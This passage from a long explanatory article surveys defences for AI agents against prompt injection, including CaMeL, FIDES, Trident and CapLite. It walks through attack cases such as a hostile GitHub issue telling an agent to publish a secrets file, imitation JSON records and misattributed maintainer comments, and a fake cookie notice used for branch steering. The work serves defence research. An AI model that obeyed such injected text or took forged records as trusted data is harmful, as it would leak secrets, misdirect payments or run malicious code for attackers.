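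An agent like Cline's would fall between these cases. It could use fixed choices to sort issues by component and severity, and identify a duplicate by its issue number. But Cline also wanted the agent to answer the people who opened issues, and a planner that receives only a question's category cannot write a useful answer.

### Choosing questions while the agent works

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that it takes work to find a schema that preserves utility. A developer has to predict which facts the planner will need for every task, and anything missing from the schema is unavailable when the agent runs.

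Beurer-Kellner and colleagues run into this difficulty in their case studies. For a tool that recommends products, they suggest having a separate reader sort each review under headings such as "good price" or "easy to use". Someone has to choose the headings first, and a customer who knows little about the product may leave out one that matters. For a programming agent, they suggest having a reader convert third-party documentation into a strict description of its functions, with names of no more than 30 characters. These names are still free text and could contain a short command, so they call an attack through such a description unlikely but do not rule it out.

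Nikolić and colleagues avoid much of the advance planning. Their system hides the parts of a web page that the page's owner has marked as untrusted and shows the planner a labelled placeholder for each. The planner can write a question about a placeholder and choose the type of answer. For example, it can request a boolean for whether the name on an account is Michael. The planner has no access to the hidden text, so an attacker cannot use that text to influence the question's wording.

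They tested this with three models on ten purpose-built websites, with ten tasks on each. Half the tasks required information from untrusted text. The agents completed as many tasks as they did without the defence, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On a working copy of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, the agents gave up on 4 of the 41 kinds of task. These required email addresses, the contents of files, or names, such as that of a project's most active contributor.

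For such tasks, the system can let the reader return a string if the user approves it first. This restored all the utility the agents had lost on GitLab, but it weakens the guarantee because safety now depends on the user noticing a hostile answer.

In a separate test on GitLab, hostile text succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts against an undefended agent and in none against the protected one. When the researchers marked the issue description as trusted, the success rate against the protected agent rose to 6 per cent. The guarantee therefore requires someone to label every untrusted element correctly, including any that a site adds in a redesign.

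### When a model applies the format

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, rely entirely on a prompted model to provide the benefits of a narrow format, so developers don't have to write schemas or split up an agent. They observe that tools usually return more than an agent needs. An agent looking up someone's email address may receive a contact record that also includes a phone number, a description and comments.

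Before each tool call, their system prompts the model to specify the data the call should return, its format and its logical limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, the system prompts the model to extract only the data that meets these conditions, and the agent continues with the extract.

Extraction doesn't help when the agent needs a long text, such as an email it has to summarise. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second module, CheckTool, which gives the tool result to the model and checks whether the model tries to call another tool. If it does, the system either rejects the result or prompts the model to delete the words that triggered the call.

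They tested the defence on AgentDojo with three attacks whose wording was fixed in advance. The table gives the results for the combination with the lowest attack success, which runs CheckTool before extraction.

| Model | Average attack success, no defence | Average attack success, both modules | Utility without attacks, no defence | Utility without attacks, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.93% | 0.11% | 61.86% | 44.33% |
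| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.49% | 0.24% | 49.48% | 27.84% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.33% | 0.00% | 83.51% | 37.11% |

The averages slightly understate how often attacks succeed because they include a run without any attack, which counts as zero. But even the strongest of the three attacks succeeded at most 0.53 per cent of the time against the two combinations that ran one module after the other. Extraction alone was less effective. With gpt-oss-120b, it let the strongest attack succeed 4.53 per cent of the time.

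The attack rates are close to those of the Berkeley agents, but here they depend on the model following the format while it reads the hostile text. If the text causes the model to return a sentence instead of a date, no code rejects the sentence. The format is therefore advisory, and the rate of 0.11 per cent measures only one model's response to three known attacks. Willison argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that even 99 per cent is a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the 1 per cent that works.

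Using both modules also cut the number of tasks Qwen3 32B completed by more than half. Yu and colleagues found that CheckTool often mistook ordinary data for an attempt to trigger a tool and removed information the agent needed.

Their system's advantage is that a developer can add it to an existing general-purpose agent without designing a schema for each task. Much of that convenience would remain if a model proposed the format and ordinary code enforced it. In Nikolić and colleagues' system, the planner already picks the type, and code rejects an answer that doesn't fit.

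### Lists filled from users' records

A fixed list of choices is safe only because it is a closed vocabulary, which the developer finished writing before the software read any untrusted data. But programmers often build lists from whatever values are in the database when the program runs.

In the support system, a developer might have the reader assign each ticket to one of four products. If the developer types the four names into the schema, an attacker can at worst get a ticket assigned to the wrong product. But if the software builds the list from labels that customers have given to earlier tickets, a customer can add a choice by inventing a label that contains an instruction. If the reader selects that label, the software finds it on the list and passes it to the planner. If the software shows the planner all the available choices, the attack may work even when the reader doesn't select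 the label.

Both lists have the type "enum", and a validator treats them the same way, so a security review has to check who can add an entry and when.

The Berkeley bug fixer has a milder form of this problem. The reader returns a harmless file number, but the software then looks it up in a list of the project's files and gives the planner the file's path, which includes a name chosen by whoever added the file. This probably made no difference in the experiment, which used established open-source projects. The design has to assume a trustworthy repository anyway, because the planner also reads the code and its comments. That assumption is weaker on an ordinary computer, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat file names as text that an attacker can control.

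When choices have to come from users' records, the software can number them and give the planner only the number of the chosen entry. The planner passes that number to a tool, which looks up the name only when it carries out the action. This keeps the attacker's words away from the planner, although the reader may still choose the wrong entry.

OpenAI advises developers to design workflows so that untrusted data never directly drives an agent's behaviour, and to extract only specific structured fields from outside input. Its examples are enums and "validated JSON". JSON, a common text format for structured data, can contain free-text strings, so developers who follow the advice get the protection of the Berkeley design only if every field the planner reads is a number, a boolean or a choice from a fixed list.

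### False values of the right type

An attacker who cannot send the planner an instruction can still try to send it a false answer. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a share-trading agent that follows social media. Someone could flood the site with dishonest negative posts about a company, and the agent would receive a score that accurately reflected those posts. They consider this kind of deception arguably distinct from prompt injection.

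The distinction is less clear when hostile text deceives the model that reads it. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, measured how often this happens when models sort news articles into four topics. They added a short note to each article saying that a wrong topic was correct. Three general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, returned the attacker's topic for between 23 and 60 per cent of the articles. Adding a sentence that claimed the label was certain raised the rate to 99 or 100 per cent. Checking for permitted labels would not have stopped any of these attacks, because the false topic was always one of them.

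Sending uncertain answers to a person would have missed most such errors in tests by Yao and colleagues. They set an alarm to go off when a model's confidence was low, aiming to flag no more than 5 per cent of normal articles. On the three language models, the alarm missed 54 to 73 per cent of the wrong labels caused by the simple note, and at least 99 per cent of those caused by the note that claimed certainty. Another of the three models, asked for a second opinion, chose the same wrong topic in 99 to 100 per cent of cases.

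The harm a false value does depends on how the agent uses it. In his 2025 post, Willison describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in his own pattern. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner never reads the notes, but hostile text in them can make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planner then follows its original plan and sends the document to the wrong person. DeepMind's system, CaMeL, records where each value came from, so that code can block an email or ask the user when the address came from an untrusted source.

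The Berkeley design would not let the planner read an email address, because it is free text, but the planner could still pass the address to a tool by its handle. Yu and colleagues report the same weakness in their own system, using the example of a payment meant for a doctor.

Even a boolean can misdirect an action. Nikolić and colleagues considered an agent that must invite someone to a GitLab project called "dotfiles". The agent cannot see the project names, so it asks the reader about each one in turn and stops at the first yes. If an attacker's project comes earlier in the list, one false yes is enough for the agent to send the invitation from the wrong project. The attacker must anticipate the task and fool the reader with only a project name, which makes this harder than an ordinary injection. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the projects at once and treating more than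 one yes as a sign of tampering.

Other values need checks that suit the action. For example, if a support agent can pay refunds, the reader might return the amount a customer says they are owed. The schema can require a number, but a customer who deceives the reader can still inflate it. Code can check the company's own order records and reject any refund larger than what the customer paid.

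## Counting how much untrusted text can influence a plan

A boolean, a number and a fixed choice are all safer than a sentence, but they are not equally safe. The Berkeley method (type-directed privilege separation) either lets a type through to the planner or keeps it out. Fields can be compared more finely by their capacity in bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values a field allows. A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit, and the status of a support ticket, which has four possible values, carries 2 bits.

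Free text can carry far more information. Suppose a ticket's title has 80 characters, each one of the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard. Each character carries log₂ 95, or about 6.57 bits, so the title carries about 526 bits.

| What the planner learns from the ticket | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the customer wants a refund | 2 | 1 |
| The status | 4 | 2 |
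| Which of four products it concerns, or none | 5 | 2.3 |
| The number of attachments, from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| A title of 80 characters | A number with 159 digits | About 526 |
| A body of 42,000 characters, the limit on Salesforce's form | A number with more than 83,000 digits | About 276,000 |

These figures are upper limits. Most 80-character strings are gibberish, so an attacker who wants a title the model can interpret has far fewer to choose from.

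FIDES, from Microsoft, and Trident, published in November 2026, use capacity to determine what information a planner may receive. Both are designed to support tasks that are difficult for an earlier system, CaMeL, whose planner receives no information from untrusted text.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

Google DeepMind researchers published CaMeL in 2025. Its planner receives the user's request and writes a complete program, in a restricted form of Python, before any tool runs. A custom interpreter then executes the program. Willison illustrates this with a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

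1. The program fetches the email, which the security policy always allows.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined reader, which returns an address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email.
3. It tries to send the reminder. The policy requires a trusted recipient, so if the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

The email can't add a step because the planner finished the program before the agent opened the email. The record of sources guards against the flaw in the dual-model pattern that lets hostile text replace Bob's address with an attacker's.

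Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and strict ones block a lot of legitimate work. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) tested their own plan-first agent on AgentDojo with and without checks on where data came from. With the checks, no attack succeeded, but the agent's baseline utility fell from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. Many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside information, and the checks also rejected plans for those tasks.

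CaMeL's planner also has to set out a task's possible steps in advance. The program it writes can include alternatives, such as sending a ticket to the billing team if the customer wants a refund and to technical support otherwise. But if the user just tells the agent to do what the ticket asks, the planner doesn't have enough information to write the program.

### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system whose planner chooses one step at a time. FIDES gives data two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. When the software combines data, it labels the result at least as strictly as each source. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text derived from both.

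FIDES also labels the planner's context. Once the context contains an untrusted email, FIDES treats everything the planner does next as influenced by that email, and ordinary code blocks any consequential tool call. To keep the context trusted, FIDES replaces untrusted results with opaque handles. It can do this field by field, so the planner might see when an email arrived but not its subject.

When the planner needs information from the hidden text, it sends the quarantined reader a question and an output schema. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from generating anything outside a given format, can guarantee that the answer fits the schema. FIDES adds the type of the answer to the answer's label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, with booleans lowest, then fixed lists, then strings. A policy can therefore allow an action after the planner has seen an untrusted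 boolean but refuse it after the planner has seen an untrusted string.

For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner fetches the emails as handles and asks the reader for a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the reader extract the details, then passes them to the calendar tool by handle. The planner receives one bit of information from the emails. An attacker could still falsify the event's time and guests, which also come from the emails and which the planner never reads.

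A policy that let only trusted information influence consequential actions would block this plan. Costa and colleagues suggest exempting boolean answers, since a boolean alone is unlikely to carry an attack.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of user tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
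| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES without checks, and none against either agent with checks, so the checks alone were enough to stop these attacks. With the checks on, the handles let the agent complete more tasks, by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model.

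Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. This made the test easier than real use, because a company setting up an agent doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will target. The researchers also left out constrained decoding, because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. The results therefore support the labels and handles, but don't show whether a policy can safely accept a one-bit answer.

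### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES on an agent much like Cline's. The agent reads GitHub issues, posts comments and can read and write files. In the demonstration, a hostile issue contains instructions for the agent to publish the contents of a secrets file.

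In the demonstration, the model reads the issue directly and follows the instruction. FIDES lets it open the file but labels the contents private. The tool for posting comments accepts only public information, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. If the issue had told the agent to overwrite a file, FIDES would have blocked that too, because the tool for writing files does not accept untrusted input. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted results from the main model, but the demonstration turns this off to show that the checks work without it.

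The announcement does not mention types ordered by capacity. Whatever the quarantined reader returns counts as untrusted, even if it is short.

Developers have to label their own data sources, and FIDES treats a tool without a label as trusted and public. A forgotten label therefore removes the protection without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default. Labelling tools might not have helped Cline, because its issue titles arrived inside the developers' prompt, and Costa and colleagues' design normally treats the developers' and user's opening messages as trusted.

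### Trident and the caterer's invoice

FIDES can label an answer with its capacity, but it doesn't add up the capacities of multiple answers. A planner could make 20 yes-or-no queries, each acceptable on its own, and receive 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages. *Trident* (2026) describes a system that keeps a running total and stops the planner from exceeding a limit.

Its main example is a request that CaMeL could not plan for. A user tells the agent that their manager, Jane, has forwarded an email from the caterer for a team event, with an invoice and some other requests. The user asks the agent to carry out the requests in the email, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it has finished. The user has specified the subject and the account, but the tasks are described only in the email.

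Trident divides the work among three models and a program:

| Component | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writer, a model | The user's request, the administrator's rules and the tool definitions | Writes the rules for this task before the agent opens the email |
| Planner, a model | The request, handles, and answers with a limited range | Proposes questions and tool calls |
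| Quarantined reader, a model | The email's text and one question form at a time | Fills in the form |
| Monitor, ordinary code | The output of every model | Checks it, counts bits and runs the tools |

The task then proceeds as follows:

1. The policy writer allows one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor in the company's records, and emails to Jane and one vendor contact. The agent cannot pay anyone yet, because the vendor is still unknown.
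2. The planner fetches the email and receives a handle.
3. The planner sends the reader a form. It asks whether the email contains an invoice, which costs 1 bit, and which of three vendors on file sent it, which costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. It also asks for the amount and a draft reply. These come back as handles and cost nothing.
4. The planner learns that the vendor is Panera and looks it up in the company's records, which count as trusted. The monitor inserts Panera's account number into the payment rule.
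5. The planner proposes paying that account the amount behind the handle. The monitor checks the account, the amount and the number of earlier payments, and then pays.
6. The planner sends the reply to the caterer and tells Jane that the work is done.

An administrator sets two budgets before the task begins. The influence budget, β, covers answers such as the vendor's name. The feedback budget, σ, covers the outcomes of questions and tool calls. An attacker may be able to make a question fail or make the monitor reject a call, and a planner that receives a failure report may change its plan. Each report of success or failure therefore uses 1 bit of σ, unless the planner could already infer the result. The amount an answer deducts from β depends on how many answers were possible, so it is the same whichever one comes back. When too little of a budget remains, the monitor withholds the answer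 or refuses the call.

A hostile version of the email gives a different bank account and asks for a list of the guests, including their dietary and access needs, to be sent to an outside address. An undefended agent would pay the attacker and send the list. Trident's monitor rejects both actions without asking the user, because the payment rule accepts only an account from the vendor's record and the outside address matches none of the rules for email. If the caterer instead adds a small fee for damage, the administrator's rules would allow a second payment to Panera, but the task's rules allow only one, so the monitor asks the user to decide.

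### What the theorem limits

*Trident* proves that, with the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions held fixed, an attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) observable traces, rounded down to a whole number. An observable trace records what the planner proposed, what replies it got, which calls the monitor carried out and whether the task finished.

The proof counts the possible sequences of replies. A reply with d possible values counts as at least log₂ d bits. The questions about the invoice and the vendor have two and three possible answers, so together they allow six combinations and use log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Adding bits corresponds to multiplying possibilities, so a planner that has used b bits has received one of at most 2^b possible sequences of replies. Untrusted text reaches the planner only through these replies, so the same replies always lead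 to the same trace.

Suppose the ticket is handled with an influence budget of β = 6 bits and a feedback budget of σ = 2 bits. The planner sends one form with fields for the ticket's status (2 bits), whether the customer wants a refund (1 bit) and which of eight categories the problem belongs to (3 bits), which uses up the influence budget. The report that the form succeeded and the outcome of one later action use up the feedback budget. The customer can write anything in the body, but the agent has at most 2⁸, or 256, possible traces. If both budgets were zero, there would be only one possible trace, and the customer could not change what the agent does.

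The trace leaves out the values behind the handles. Payments of $74 and $4,900 to the same account produce the same trace if the planner passes the amount by handle. The theorem limits only which actions the agent takes, so separate rules, such as the $5,000 cap, have to limit the values in those actions.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Every tool call goes through the monitor, and each model receives only what the design gives it. The planner cannot even see how long a step took.
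- Tools correctly declare what they read and change, and the software tracks which stored data depends on untrusted text.
- The administrator's rules stay fixed during the task, and both the user and the approval screen are trustworthy.
- Calls run one at a time, and every call that the monitor permits succeeds.

No assumption requires a model to behave well. The proof holds even if the attacker controls the reader completely.

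The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The proof covers a formal description of the monitor. They used another program to verify selected parts of the monitor's Python code, but not all of it. The guarantee also doesn't cover a tool that wrongly declares the data it reads.

A limit of 256 traces may be small enough to check them all, but the limits in realistic use are much larger. In the paper's harder benchmark, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even a total of 24 bits would allow nearly 17 million traces.

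### One false "yes"

A short list of possible actions offers little protection if one of them is disastrous. Suppose a support agent asks the reader whether a customer wants their account deleted, and deletes it if the answer is yes. The answer carries 1 bit, but a false "yes" would destroy the customer's data. A 526-bit title that only a human reads could easily do less harm.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen, so its program has to include alternatives for whatever might appear. Their programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 for CaMeL's on AgentDojo. At each branch, a quarantined model looks at the screen and another returns true or false. In one attack, an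 advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The agent followed its branch for dismissing cookie notices and clicked through to the attacker's website, without departing from its program.

*Decision Hijacking* (2026) reports a similar result for Jev, a system that assigns probabilities to a declared set of actions. In the tests, Jev never returned an action outside the set, but untrusted text changed the probabilities of the actions in it.

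*Trident* concedes that a single bit can select a harmful action if the rules permit it. The remedy is to write the rules as if the attacker will choose the branch. In the caterer's task, a false answer could send the payment to Starbucks, another vendor on file, and a false amount could raise it to $5,000, but no branch can pay an account outside the vendor records. Similarly, the developer of a support agent could write code that rejects a deletion unless the account's owner has logged in and confirmed it.

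In Trident's tests with gpt-oss-120b, only one of 909 attacks succeeded. The attack, from AgentDojo, made the agent visit a web page. It succeeded because the administrator's rules were too loose and let any task in the Slack tests open web pages without approval.

Good rules are harder to write for agents that click, because a click might close a notice or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues concluded that such rules would be difficult to apply and tried other safeguards, such as asking a second model to check what the first had seen. They also devised attacks that exploit weaknesses in those safeguards. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) returns to fixed rules with a system called COBRA, which sets permissions for each branch in advance and checks the web request that a click produces, along with any MCP calls. COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from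 four published benchmarks.

### Trident against CaMeL, Progent and FIDES

Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide on a plan. The Trident paper therefore introduces ReplanInject, which has 45 tasks in banking, office work, team messaging and travel. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on untrusted text that contains the attack, so an agent cannot score well by refusing to read that text.

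The researchers compared Trident with CaMeL, FIDES and Progent. Progent has a model write a list of permissions from the user's request and revise it as tool results arrive. The researchers avoided the newest models, which already resist the attacks in these benchmarks. Trident completed 54 to 74 per cent of ReplanInject tasks under attack, depending on the model.

The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 for runs under attack. The attack success figures assume that the user approves every request, which is the worst case for a system that asks for approval.

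| System | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success | ReplanInject tasks completed | ReplanInject attack success | Approval requests per ReplanInject run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% | None |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% | None |
| Progent | 64.0% | 4.6% | 35.4% | 33.1% | 2.09 |
| FIDES | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% | None |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% | 1.19 |
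| Trident | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0.91 |

CaMeL was as secure as expected but could rarely complete its tasks. In 574 of its 1,215 ReplanInject runs, with and without attacks, its policy blocked a call unrelated to any attacker because the call depended on untrusted data. Progent was more useful, but the model that revises its permissions reads tool results, so hostile text could lead it to permit the attacker's action.

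FIDES with approvals did better than Trident on one of the two models tested. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 75.2 per cent of ReplanInject tasks under attack, against Trident's 64.4 per cent, but it asked for approval more often, 1.46 times per run compared with 1.18. In 90 per cent of those FIDES runs, the planner read free text derived from untrusted data. After that, the user's judgement was the only check on a call that broke the policy. In Trident, a call that the user approves must still satisfy the administrator's rules.

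Most of Trident's failures under attack came from 18 tasks in which the text decides which actions to take, as in the caterer's email. Nearly all the successful attacks also came from tasks like these, because the attacker's action looks like one more item on the list. If the user had rejected every request naming the attacker's target, all the ReplanInject attacks on Trident and on FIDES with approvals would have failed, but 11.9 per cent of those on Progent with GPT-4.1 would still have succeeded.

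Real users will be less careful than that. At most 8.8 per cent of Trident's approval requests in attacked ReplanInject runs showed the attacker's call, so a user would mostly see legitimate requests and could get used to approving them. CaMeL's designers raised the same worry about its approval requests. *Trident* estimates that if users wrongly approved one in ten of the requests that showed the attacker's call, at most 0.6 per cent of attacks would succeed.

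The bit budgets did not contribute to any of these results, because the researchers set them high enough that no run reached the limit. The protection came from the handles, the rules and the user. The researchers estimated the effect of lower limits by replaying the recorded runs. With GPT-4.1, a cap of 32 bits on each budget would have lowered attack success from 4.1 to 3.1 per cent and task completion from 54.2 to 49.0 per cent. With the other models, it would have lowered attack success to between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent and reduced task completion by 8 to 15 points. On this evidence, the budgets are a modest extra safeguard, and most of the security comes from the rules about what the agent may do.

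Hiding the text did little harm. Of the 48 failed runs with GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 that the researchers examined, only one failed because the planner needed text that Trident kept behind a handle. In most of the others, a model made a mistake, such as choosing the wrong record. Hiding text hurt the Berkeley bug fixer far more, probably because a bug report is harder than an office task to reduce to a few values.

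Trident's extra models make it expensive. A ReplanInject run cost between $0.10 and $0.24, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. Someone also has to write the administrator's rules, although a generic set that allowed all reading and restricted all writing did nearly as well with GPT-4.1.

### CapLite and the message body

The draft reply to the caterer added no bits to the count, because the planner never read it. But the quarantined reader wrote it with the hostile email in its context, so the email could still influence what the recipient reads. FIDES can likewise allow untrusted text in the body of a message as long as the recipient is trusted.

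Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) show in *CapLite* how much protection is possible without restricting that text. They designed their system for small models, which often fail to write the programs and policies other defences need. One model they tried with CaMeL failed to produce a working program in 68 per cent of runs.

CapLite's planner receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions. The planner commits to every call that will send or change something before the agent reads anything else. Ordinary code then checks the arguments that determine whom or what each call affects, including recipients, amounts, record numbers and web addresses. Each must exactly match a value in the user's request, so a request that mentions 100 does not authorise a payment of 1. If a value appears only in a tool result, CapLite asks the user to confirm it. It would ask before paying the caterer, for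 example, because the user never stated the amount.

Xu and colleagues ran 13,935 attacks from AgentDojo against CapLite on 15 models, and none succeeded, partly because the list of calls was fixed. When they let the planner add calls after reading tool results, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, because some attackers' goals used only values that the user had mentioned. The full design completed 29.0 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2 per cent for the undefended agent, mostly because the small models planned badly.

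The checks do not cover message bodies, titles, dates or the agent's final answer to the user. Suppose a support worker asks the agent to email a summary of a customer's ticket to Maria in the billing team, and provides Maria's address. The customer who wrote the ticket cannot influence where the email goes, but may influence every sentence in it. A malicious customer could word the ticket so that the summary says a manager has approved a refund. If Maria uses an agent to read her email, that agent receives the summary as a tool result, in a message from a colleague.

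The figure of zero excludes attacks of this sort. One of AgentDojo's attackers only wants a particular sentence to appear in the final answer. Xu and colleagues left its 20 test cases out of each model's attack count because CapLite does not defend against this attack. In one run they describe, a hotel review contained the sentence, and CapLite repeated it in its answer. CaMeL did not, because its planner never read the review.

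Checking the recipient gives even less protection when the worker asks the agent to reply to the person who wrote the ticket. The address is then correct, and CapLite does not prevent the body from including private records that the agent has looked up. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues identified this risk in email assistants. An enforced check that limits the agent to one customer's records would reduce it.

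## When the model misreads which fields it can trust

A customer can write in a ticket that a manager has approved a refund. If an agent thinks the manager wrote this, it may pay the refund without looking for proof. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call attacks that cause this kind of mistake "agent data injection" and study them in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. Their attacks succeeded about half the time against an agent that resisted nearly every planted instruction.

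### Untrusted text taken for trusted data

Choi and colleagues divide what an agent reads into instructions, trusted data and untrusted data. The tool or the agent generates the trusted data. In an email record, the trusted data includes the sender's address, the message ID and all the field names. The subject and body are untrusted because whoever sends the email can write anything in them.

A pair of formulas expresses the difference between the two kinds of injection. In simplified notation, M is the model's output, I the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U.

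- Instruction injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U). The model responds almost as if the attacker's text had been part of its instructions.
- Agent data injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U). The model responds almost as if the tool itself had supplied the attacker's text.

In the second case, the agent still does what the user asked but relies on a false fact. Choi and colleagues contrast their attack, agent data injection, with one in which other researchers hid invented work experience in CVs to bias a model that screened applicants. The invented experience was an ordinary lie, since the model still treated the CV as the applicant's own account. In agent data injection, the model is wrong about where the information came from, so a warning to distrust what strangers write doesn't help.

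### Valid to a parser, ambiguous to a model

Tools often return records as JSON, which uses punctuation to show where each field begins and ends. An ordinary program reads JSON with a parser, which follows exact rules. If someone types similar punctuation into the body of an email, the software that creates the record marks it as ordinary text. The parser then keeps it in the body, so the program always finds one email with one sender.

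A language model receives the same record as a sequence of tokens and infers its structure from how the text looks. If part of the body resembles another email record, the model may treat it as a separate email from whatever sender the attacker named. No check of the record's format would catch this, because the tool has worked correctly and the error arises only when the model reads the record.

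This attack is harder to prevent than SQL injection because even an approximate imitation of structure can fool a model. In SQL injection, an attacker has to produce the exact characters that the database treats as structure, so programmers know what to neutralise. When Choi and colleagues tried imitations that no JSON parser would accept as structure, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still gave the attacker's answer in 35.8 to 43.3 per cent of cases.

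According to Choi and colleagues, training models to respect role markers does not currently protect the boundaries within a tool result, such as the one between an author's name and a comment.

### Attacks on web and coding agents

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on six products. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser can operate websites. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are coding assistants that can run commands on a programmer's computer.

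| Products | Who could write the hostile text | What the model got wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three web agents | Anyone able to post a product review | Which button it was clicking | A request to summarise reviews could end in a purchase |
| The three coding agents | Anyone able to comment on a GitHub issue | Who had written a comment | The agent ran a stranger's command as a maintainer's fix |
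| The three coding agents | Anyone able to propose a change to the code | Which checks it had already made | The agent accepted malicious code without reading it |

In the test with GitHub comments, the user told the agents to apply only fixes from the project's maintainers. The agents generally obeyed and refused commands from other people. But the rule depended on the model to identify the author, so a command falsely attributed to a maintainer was enough to satisfy it.

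The attack on code review exploited the agent's record of its own work. The agent has to fetch a proposed change before reviewing it, and the hostile text misled the model into treating the change as already fetched and the code as harmless. The attack invented an entire tool result without falsifying any field of the proposal.

Asking users to confirm actions did not reliably help, because the messages they saw were either too vague or repeated the agent's mistaken reasoning.

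An attacker has to know how the agent lays out its data. This is public for an open-source tool and usually easy to find out for a program that runs on the attacker's own computer. Layouts that exist only on a provider's servers are harder to discover, although the researchers managed it for the coding agents.

### Vendor responses and newer models

The researchers reported the attack to the vendors before publishing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser's developers had not replied when the paper appeared. According to FPT IS's *Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by a Vietnamese security company, the researchers sent the reports in January 2026, and nobody is known to have used the attack outside research. The analysis also relays a statement from Woohyuk Choi, the study's first author, that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or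 planned".

More recent models were still vulnerable to the shopping attack. Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection* that it worked on Claude in Chrome with Claude Opus 4.8. FPT IS dates this retest to July 2026 and says the attack also worked with Claude Sonnet 5. In the Opus 4.8 run, the model identified the deception after clicking the button and refused to dismiss the receipt, but the shop had already accepted the order.

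Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported progress against prompt injection in general. According to news summaries collected in The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection*, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by another of its models, and Anthropic described Opus 5.5, announced in September 2026, as more resistant than Opus 5. These reports are weak evidence about data injection, because a model can resist planted instructions very well and still misread a record, as the tests of GPT-5.2 had already shown.

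### Six models on JSON and web pages

To measure the misreading separately from an agent's other behaviour, Choi and colleagues asked six models from late 2025 questions about individual tool results. Some questions required one value, such as the author of the first comment, and others required a total, such as the number of events in a calendar. The 157 test cases covered emails, calendars, cloud files, GitHub issues and comments, reviews of academic papers, and web pages. Most of the JSON came from real services, with personal details removed, and the researchers generated the web pages.

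An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data.

| Model | Attack success, JSON | Attack success, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models correctly answered at least 97.8 per cent of questions about web pages and 81.2 to 84.8 per cent of questions about JSON records. The web format was easier to imitate because, as in the real web agents, nothing marked a reviewer's imitation of the page's structure as ordinary text.

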